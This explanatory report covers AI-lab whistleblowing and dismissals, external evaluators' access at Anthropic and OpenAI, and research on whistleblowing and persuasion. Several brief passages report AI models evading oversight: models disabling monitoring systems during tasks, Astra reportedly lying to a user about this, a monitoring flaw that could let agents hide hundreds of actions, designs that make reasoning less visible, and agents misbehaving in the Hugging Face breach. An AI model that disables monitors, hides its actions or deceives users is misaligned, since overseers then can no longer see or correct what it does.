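Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several others, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper about language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. They argued that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy, and that the models would absorb prejudices from internet text because there was too much of it for developers to check properly. They also warned that fluent text could fool readers into thinking a model understood what it produced. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability.

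That November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including being told who had criticised the paper, and said she would work out a leaving date if Google couldn't meet them. She also emailed an internal group for women in AI research, criticising Google's record on diversity and advising colleagues to stop wasting effort on its diversity paperwork.

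On 2 December Gebru announced that Google had fired her. Google said it had rejected her conditions and accepted her resignation, effective immediately because of the email to colleagues. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before it was due, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that reviewers often approved papers at such short notice.

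Both sides agree that she had said she might leave. But she had not set a date, and Google ended her employment before she could, so "dismissal" seems a fairer word than "resignation".

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a letter asking the company to explain the decision and commit to academic freedom. A week after Timnit Gebru's departure, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that it had led some employees to question their place at the company, and he promised a review. He did not say the decision was wrong, and Google did not reinstate her.

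### Margaret Mitchell and Google's research review

Mitchell used a script to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and sex inequality and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, since a company that wants to dismiss a critic may wait until she breaks a rule.

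On the day Mitchell lost her job, Dean announced the results of the promised review. He said Google would handle sensitive departures differently, tie some executives' pay to diversity goals and assign more staff to employee retention. Google did not publish what the review had found about Gebru.

The process for approving papers changed less. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for sensitive topics that year, and that managers had asked some authors to sound more positive about its technology. In February 2021 an executive promised staff clearer and more consistent reviews by the middle of the year, and teams began testing a questionnaire that assessed a project's risks. The protests probably hastened these changes, but Google still decided what its researchers could publish. In early 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a serious competitor, Dean told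 staff that Google would hold back more of its AI research until it had turned the results into products.

### What became of the paper and the team

Google drew attention to the paper by trying to keep its name off it. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and summarised its argument two days after Gebru's departure, three months before it appeared at a conference. Other researchers have since cited the paper thousands of times, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Some of that fame came from ChatGPT, which gave millions of people a reason to wonder whether a chatbot understood them. But the early coverage was almost entirely about the dispute, and few conference papers get any newspaper coverage before publication.

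The paper had little effect on the growth in the size of language models, which it had criticised. In 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). That was about three times as many as the largest well-known model had when Gebru and her colleagues were writing.

Google kept the Ethical AI team but put it under a new executive, Marian Croak, and in May 2021 it announced plans to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. But the people who had made the team outspoken kept leaving. Samy Bengio, the manager who had supported Gebru, resigned in April 2021, and two more members left in 2022 for the research institute she had founded. Even with a larger ethics staff, Google could therefore have fewer researchers willing to challenge it in public.

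### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had refused to sign the staff letter that demanded Altman's return. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking information. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

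In a podcast interview that June, he said he had removed anything sensitive from the document first. He thought OpenAI had really dismissed him over a memo that called its defences against foreign spies inadequate. He had sent the memo to board members after a security incident. He said the company warned him for doing so, and later told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again. Zvi cautioned that this was only one side of the story, and noted that OpenAI had not answered after more than a week. In July OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

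Neither side has published the document, the memo or the dismissal record. The podcast probably did not prompt OpenAI to appoint a former head of the National Security Agency to its board nine days after it appeared, since companies usually take much longer to recruit a director. Aschenbrenner became far more prominent. He published a long series of essays predicting rapid progress in AI and calling for much tighter security, and then started an investment fund.

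### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang feared that people would no longer be able to see how AI models reason. Since late 2024, OpenAI's most capable models have written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's staff read these records to find out what the agents had done in the Hugging Face breach. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang co-wrote it, as did leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

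By the summer of 2026, AI company staff were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI. In August he and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it.

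As part of his job at OpenAI, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

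### What each side says about the dismissals

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini, who wrote *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR. The company had some reason to worry about its secrets. According to The Free Press Journal, police had arrested a man weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

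The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, while Balesni says they told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI then told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which makes her dismissal harder to understand.

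OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after a leak investigation. They had pressed for more outside oversight, and at least one of them had used Signal for work with Greenblatt. The company says the use of Signal was part of the reason for the dismissals but not the only one. It hasn't published its findings or identified the information and policies at issue, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a sensible rule or used it against people it found troublesome. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages, which Korbak calls basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

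On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, protect open disagreement and honour its promise to admit outside evaluators. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR.

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what he called a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has had trouble with misbehaving models. OpenAI's conduct may yet come out in court, though perhaps not its conduct in the dismissals. The attorney general opened his investigation in September, before the dismissals, and none of the reported allegations concerns the three researchers.

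### Fear among colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening. These accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, but they are believable. Balesni had gone to a director and an executive, and Korbak had an official role dealing with METR, yet both lost their jobs. An employee who doesn't know which rule they broke can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake.

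An anonymous survey of AI company staff, taken before and after a dismissal, would best show whether the dismissal changed their willingness to report a danger and whom they would tell. Nobody appears to have published one. The survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite is a poor substitute, because those workers had civil service protections that AI researchers lack. Even California's SB 53 would not clearly have protected OpenAI's researchers if they had warned outside evaluators of a danger, because it covers reports to officials and managers.

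The signatures on open letters give a little more evidence of whether dismissals make staff cautious. Two months after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. His dismissal may have made them cautious, but the exit agreements gave them another reason to hide their names. In July 2026 most of the employees who signed the pacing letter used their names, but that letter criticised no company. A similar letter criticising OpenAI, published after October, would be much stronger evidence of how free staff still felt to speak.

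People at Google kept speaking out after the dismissals, at least at first. Thousands signed the letter for Gebru, and Mitchell and Bengio both defended her while they still worked there. Some of the most outspoken people then left, so there would have been less criticism from Google's ethics researchers a year later even if nobody had become more afraid to speak.

### Publicity for the original concern

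Gebru's paper gained readers because the public had not heard its argument before Google objected. The OpenAI researchers' main concern was already public when they were dismissed. On 9 September, three weeks before the dismissals, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI how Astra's design would affect people's ability to oversee its agents, and why the company had deployed a model that it admitted was harder to monitor. The dismissals brought the subject to more readers, but they did not put it on Congress's agenda.

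OpenAI's disclosures may have helped the researchers' case more than the publicity did. According to The Hans India, the company revealed two instances in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one of them, Astra reportedly lied to the user about doing so.

The dismissals had a clearer effect on the argument over outside evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) says that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. All three writers support whistleblowers, and OpenAI disputes the claim about the firings. When the company announced its evaluation programme in November, the three dismissed researchers, who were free to speak because they no longer worked there, publicly criticised it as a retreat from what Altman had promised.

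### METR's access at Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can look for dangers without any employee risking their career. When METR reviewed a risk report for Anthropic in 2025, it relied on the company's existing documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A year later Anthropic went much further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

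Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR could publish without the company's approval. Anthropic could ask for cuts only in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR could describe what it had removed and say whether it thought the cuts were justified.

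Anthropic made an exception for model design, asking its staff not to share "model architectures" with METR because of the risk of leaks, the Journal reported. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were worried about this same subject. METR might notice that a model's reasoning had become harder to read, but Anthropic's staff were not supposed to explain the design that caused it.

An early report showed how much a company can still withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, which went beyond the categories announced three weeks earlier. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers knew that something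 was missing, which they usually don't when a company publishes its own assessment. They still had to trust METR about what the evidence showed.

### Evaluators' access at OpenAI

On 12 September Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic. METR and Redwood had already tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR also spent six days on site for its separate inquiry into Hugging Face, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much to read.

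OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The terms for the other three can be compared with the earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | Size and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Broad summary, with no right to disclose what OpenAI cut |
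| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, with exceptions such as model design | No prior approval, limited cuts, which METR can describe |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, with a right to explain the effect of any cuts |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests | Results on released models only |
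| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Length not announced | Records and versions of the model from the largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI removes confidential material |

Reinforcement learning, in the last row, is training by reward. METR can choose what to investigate within that one training run, but OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors may learn things the public doesn't.

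In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can approve the members of some evaluation teams and decide which employees they meet. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but critics without that conflict also see a gap between what OpenAI promised and the terms it set. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. OpenAI told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects its relationships with the evaluators to deepen.

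Evaluators therefore gained access at both companies, far more at Anthropic. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR. It did not, but it offered less than Altman had promised. The dismissals probably did not cause the narrow terms. Balesni wrote that outside evaluators were already negotiating over small improvements in the week he left, and the Journal reported that a senior OpenAI executive had wanted to keep them from seeing the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face inquiry. The dismissals do not explain the expansion either, since Altman had made his promise before them and OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord.

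### Whether evaluators can replace whistleblowers

Evaluators can publish findings without losing their salaries, and they can test claims that employees could only report. But they still need employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots, and she criticised OpenAI for not giving any of the four evaluators access to its internal Slack.

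The rules for Apollo are particularly awkward for a worried employee. If someone not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can disclose that OpenAI refused. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to warn Apollo without the company finding out would have to break the procedure, six weeks after it dismissed three colleagues for allegedly mishandling information.

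As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. An employee who sees the company break a promise can report the breach to California's attorney general, but an evaluator studying a single training run may never learn of it.

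## Studies of many cases and experiments on persuasion

Frances Haugen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon are well known, but many other employees have reported something alarming without attracting much attention, whether or not they achieved anything. A list of famous cases therefore can't show how often speaking up works. Researchers can estimate this better by collecting cases regardless of fame, such as every shareholder lawsuit from a given period or every complaint to a set of hotlines. Most of this research concerns financial fraud, which leaves better records than AI risk does.

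### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version published 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales began with 2,171 American shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept only cases involving domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. A few more exclusions left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to work out who had first brought it to light.

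Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. The media and industry regulators outside finance exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The media's share rose to 24% when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

Fame was a poor guide to who had exposed a fraud. Sherron Watkins became known as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal because they were looking for whoever triggered the scandal. They may have credited journalists too often, since an employee could have secretly tipped off a reporter. They could also count only the frauds that somebody exposed.

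Employees did not identify themselves in 45% of the cases they exposed. Among those who did, 82% alleged that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties because they spoke up.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was supposed to protect corporate whistleblowers from retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that its protections affected how many frauds employees exposed. Their data end only two years after the Act, which may be too early to see an effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that California's SB 53 will produce many disclosures just by forbidding retaliation.

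### Penalties, deterrence and internal complaints

Whistleblowers may also help after an investigation has started. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared US government cases that involved a whistleblower with cases that didn't. They identified many of the whistleblowers from 934 complaints that employees filed between 2002 and 2010 with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley.

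Penalties were much higher in the cases with a whistleblower. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports estimated penalties for companies of $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one. The estimated prison sentences for convicted employees were 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without one.

Whistleblowers may be more likely to appear in the worst cases, which would bring large penalties anyway. In an earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, the same researchers, Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), tried to account for this by adjusting for how long the fraud had lasted, how many senior executives it involved and how far the share price fell when the public found out. They could not adjust for factors they had no measure of, such as how blatant the emails were.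 They also estimated the extra penalty for a company at about $77 million, more than three times the gap in the published version. A few enormous fines can change these averages a lot, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

In 135 of the 148 whistleblowing cases, the employee's complaint came after the investigation had begun. The researchers usually had to use the date of the retaliation complaint, so some of these people had probably spoken up earlier. Even so, insiders often seem to strengthen a case that somebody else started, as Arturo Béjar did for the states that sued Meta.

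*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that companies cut back on misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance after an employee's allegation, compared with a control group. The difference lasted for at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde attributes the change to managers knowing that the SEC may now be looking at them more closely.

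Some of the improvement might have happened without any complaint. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that the accused companies had been more likely than others to misreport beforehand. Companies at their worst have more room to improve, and a control group corrects for this only if its members were behaving about as badly at the start.

The threat of exposure can also affect people who have not been caught. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) found that depositors pulled money out of tax havens after the first leak of customer data from a bank there. Banks known to help tax evaders lost market value, but banks with no known ties to evasion did not. Later leaks had smaller effects, perhaps because customers and investors already knew that bank staff might leak data.

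Most employees who report a problem never go to a regulator. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for these companies. More than half of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 0.7% were about accounting, the subject for which the law had required hotlines.

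Companies that received more internal whistleblowing reports went on to face fewer major lawsuits and pay less in government fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of an earlier draft, compares an average company with one whose hotline was one standard deviation busier, or busier than roughly five in six companies. Over the next three years, the company with the busier hotline had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

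The hotline may not be the cause, since a well-run company may both encourage complaints and stay out of court. But the finding is evidence against the common assumption that a company with many complaints must be in trouble. If OpenAI published how many reports its Integrity Line receives, a rising number would not necessarily be a sign of trouble.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is unusual in publishing the outcomes of all the reports it reviewed, including the unsuccessful ones. Its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* records that 51% of the reviews it finished that year resulted in direct action. Most of this was fairly mild, such as making inquiries with the firm. Only 4.6% of reviews led to something serious, such as enforcement action or a restriction on what the firm could do. So a concern taken to an established regulator, with clear powers and a large staff,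 leads to some action about half the time but rarely to strong action.

### Paid rewards

The US government has offered money to whistleblowers since 1863. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are especially common in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues therefore compared health care with other industries to test whether rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in all other industries, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between industries. The successful claimants in their sample collected an average of $46.7 million.

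An earlier draft of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that rewards for whistleblowers influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits, though people worry that rewards will attract baseless accusations. In July 2026 the lawyer Jonathan Fisher recommended letting British prosecutors pay whistleblowers too (Coyle, 2026, *Give UK fraud enforcers whistleblowing incentive powers, Fisher report urges*).

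*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by accounting professor Ronghuo Zheng, who argues that oversized payouts can discourage employees from talking to their managers, which delays a fix. That delay would be a serious problem at an AI company, where a manager might be able to postpone a release next week and a regulator might take a year to open a case.

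The size of a reward also depends on the size of the penalty. The $6,250 that New York City's proposal might pay for a single violation is far smaller than the payments that led health care workers to come forward.

### Why fraud is an easier case than AI risk

An accountant who reports fraud can point to a false entry already in the books. The entry is illegal, and investigators can eventually establish who made it. A researcher who thinks a new model might escape human control is predicting something that may never happen, and releasing the model may be legal. If her company releases it and nothing goes wrong, nobody will know whether she was mistaken or the company was lucky.

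Some of the fraud results apply less well than others when an AI danger breaks no law. Rewards depend on a penalty that the government can share, and a lawful release brings no penalty. Wilde's explanation for deterrence depends on managers fearing a regulator, but California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on such a danger. Stiffer sentences cannot be used to measure success when there is no crime. The findings on hotlines may carry over better, because a company can fix a problem whether or not it is illegal.

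The findings on who notices wrongdoing may also apply to AI companies. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees expose fraud partly because they come across it in their normal work, while outsiders have to go looking. This is at least as true of problems with AI models that a company uses only internally. There is also little reason to expect retaliation to be rarer at AI companies than elsewhere.

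Breaches of SB 53, such as a large developer ignoring its own safety framework, are much closer to fraud. An employee can prove them with documents, so the research on fraud is a reasonable guide to these reports, though a poor one to cases where a researcher believes the company is keeping all its promises and is still heading for disaster.

### How often employee activism succeeds

Nobody seems to have reliably measured how often AI companies give in to staff who protest about dangers to the public. Belfield chose prominent examples from 2013 to 2019 to illustrate the subject. They include some disappointments, such as the letters asking companies to stop working with US immigration agencies, but examples chosen this way can't provide a success rate.

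Belfield is more useful on the conditions for success. Drawing on research about other groups of experts, Belfield suggests that experts persuade governments best when an issue is prominent but still uncertain, when they know the people in charge and when they agree among themselves. It also helps to act before officials have settled the terms of the debate. Staff have more power over an employer when they are scarce and when the company sells to the public. Google therefore had more to fear from a scandal than Palantir, whose customers are mostly large organisations. Belfield expected experts' influence to shrink as the debate became more fixed and more political, and Google's return to military work fits that prediction.

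Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, drew on an archive of more than 300 collective actions by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. Only 25 involved AI, and ten of those were protests against particular contracts. The researchers used the 25 cases to describe how disputes develop, from an employee noticing a harm to managers deciding how to respond, not to calculate how often employees win.

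A success rate calculated from such an archive would be hard to trust, because the archive contains only actions that news outlets reported. If staff make 100 demands and employers meet 20 of them, the true success rate is 20%. But if newspapers cover 18 of the successes and only 24 of the 80 failures, the archive will hold 42 actions and show a success rate of 43%. The archive could also understate the rate, since reporters may not hear about a company that quietly drops a project after an internal complaint.

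*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), a later study, does record failures. It covers 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which AI harmed workers, and notes whether the employer fixed the problem by repairing the system, abandoning it or compensating the people it hurt. Workers with recognised expertise or in-demand skills were more likely to get a fix. Those with neither generally had to rely on courts or regulators.

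These workers were protesting harm to themselves, like the Uber drivers who objected to an algorithm that fired people, whereas an engineer who objects to a weapons contract is asking for something more expensive on behalf of strangers. But the pattern matches what happened to contractors, who gained less than employees from both the Google walkout and SB 53.

Success also seems to be getting rarer. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, attributes this partly to harsher retaliation and partly to contracts with clauses that bar a company from cancelling because of worker pressure. Such a clause binds the company even if its executives come to agree with the workers.

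### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In a 1966 paper, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether people trust a speaker more when he has something to lose. Students read a newspaper interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the authorities should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, but when he argued for more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor, despite his much lower standing.

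Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken worked out in 1978 why this might happen. Listeners can suspect a speaker of reporting bias, which means he knows the truth but has a reason not to tell it, or of knowledge bias, which means his background has given him a one-sided view, so that he is sincere but wrong. Their participants read a speech in favour of protecting the environment. It persuaded them more if they believed the speaker had a business background or had been talking to a business audience, because in either case they had expected him to take the other side.

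Giving up shares to warn about AI gives a researcher a good answer to the charge of reporting bias, but not to the charge of knowledge bias. Someone who joined a safety team because he already feared AI, and worked with colleagues who felt the same, may be honest and still have a one-sided view. Geoffrey Hinton was less open to either charge because he had changed his mind about technology he had helped to build.

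The effect also depends on what listeners think the speaker has to gain. Critics who suspected Dario Amodei of courting investors took his warnings as a sales pitch rather than as statements against his own interest.

The extra persuasion from a trusted source may not last. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For an article on atomic submarines, the trusted source was Robert Oppenheimer and the distrusted one was Pravda. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of readers had moved towards the position of the articles from trusted sources, compared with about 7% for the others. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because people remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later experiments have not always reproduced this result. If it holds for AI, a famous name would help a warning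 most in the first few weeks, which may be long enough to get a hearing in Congress but not to pass a law.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

Recent experiments on AI risk have mostly varied the message rather than the speaker. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from everyday problems. The experiments did not test whether people would have reacted more strongly to a warning from an insider.

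*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a design that could answer that question with small changes. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a randomly assigned packet of material. Four packets described either language models or recommendation systems, in language that did or didn't make them sound human. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society.

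To test whether a warning's source affects how persuasive it is, researchers could give everyone the same warning and change only the person it is attributed to. One group would read that it came from an engineer who had resigned, another from an engineer still at the company, and others from a professor or a campaigner. A second survey a month later would show whether any difference lasted. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points between two groups. Many universities could afford this, but no experiment of this kind on AI risk seems to have been published so far.

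*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard in which the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion. People who had known less about the subject changed their views more. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

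The general public shouldn't be expected to respond the same way, because these people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or higher before the talk. No comparison group heard a different talk, so some of the change may reflect what people felt they ought to say after listening to a speaker. Everyone also heard the same speaker, so the survey can't separate the effect of the person from that of the argument. The autumn 2026 polls can't separate them either.

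### What a resignation proves

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees and the danger from its work is small. Even then, a few people will be unusually anxious, or will misread something they have seen. Say that each employee has a 0.1% chance of resigning in alarm, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.7%. So the chance of at least one alarmed resignation is

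1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.993, or about 99%.

Now suppose the danger is large, and this raises each employee's chance of resigning to 1%. At least one resignation is then practically certain. But one was almost certain even at the lower chance, so an outsider who hears that somebody has resigned learns almost nothing about whether the danger is large.

The table shows how far different kinds of evidence should move an outsider who initially sees a 10% chance that the danger is large. The figures for the leaked record are invented, like the others, but are meant to be plausible.

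| What the outsider learns | Chance of this if the danger is small | Chance of this if the danger is large | Belief that the danger is large, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 5,000 employees has resigned in alarm | 99.3% | Almost 100% | 10.1% |
| At least one member of a particular 50-person team has resigned in alarm | 4.9% | 39.5% | 47% |
| A leaked record shows that the model failed a key safety test | 5% | 50% | 53% |

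The second row applies only if the outsider picked the team before anyone resigned. The first row still applies to someone who hears about a resignation and then notices that it came from a small team, because the company has 100 such teams and a resignation from any of them would have made the news.

An outsider can learn more from the number of resignations than from the fact that someone resigned. On these assumptions, the outsider should expect about five resignations if the danger is small and about 50 if it is large. Exactly five would therefore be strong evidence that the danger is small, even though headlines about five people leaving in alarm would be terrifying.

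Real employees don't decide independently, because they read the same news and one departure can encourage others. Ten resignations in a week may therefore reflect one discovery or one persuasive colleague. The 0.1% is also a guess, and it may be too low. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Those figures cover whole careers and all kinds of harm, but they suggest that leaving on principle is not especially rare in this field. If the true rate is higher than 0.1%, a single resignation is even less informative.

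Knowing what share of the staff agree with the person who left would help much more. A resignation looks the same from outside whether five colleagues share the fear or 3,000 do. An anonymous survey of a few hundred randomly chosen employees could distinguish between these cases. Open letters are less informative because people who agree may be afraid to sign. The replies to Coxon's post gave some idea of how common his view was, but they came only from colleagues willing to state their views publicly.

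Widespread agreement among employees could still be misleading if a company mostly hires people who already fear AI. But hiring could hardly explain a large change within months. If the share of staff who expected a catastrophe rose from 20% in the spring to 60% in the autumn, after they had worked with a new model, outsiders would have good reason to ask what those employees had seen.

Documents can answer that question, as Haugen's files did at Facebook. Given a record of a failed safety test, a sceptic could check how the company ran the test and whether the company repeated it. A staff survey could confirm what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, but only evidence about the models could support his forecast that humanity will probably lose control of AI.
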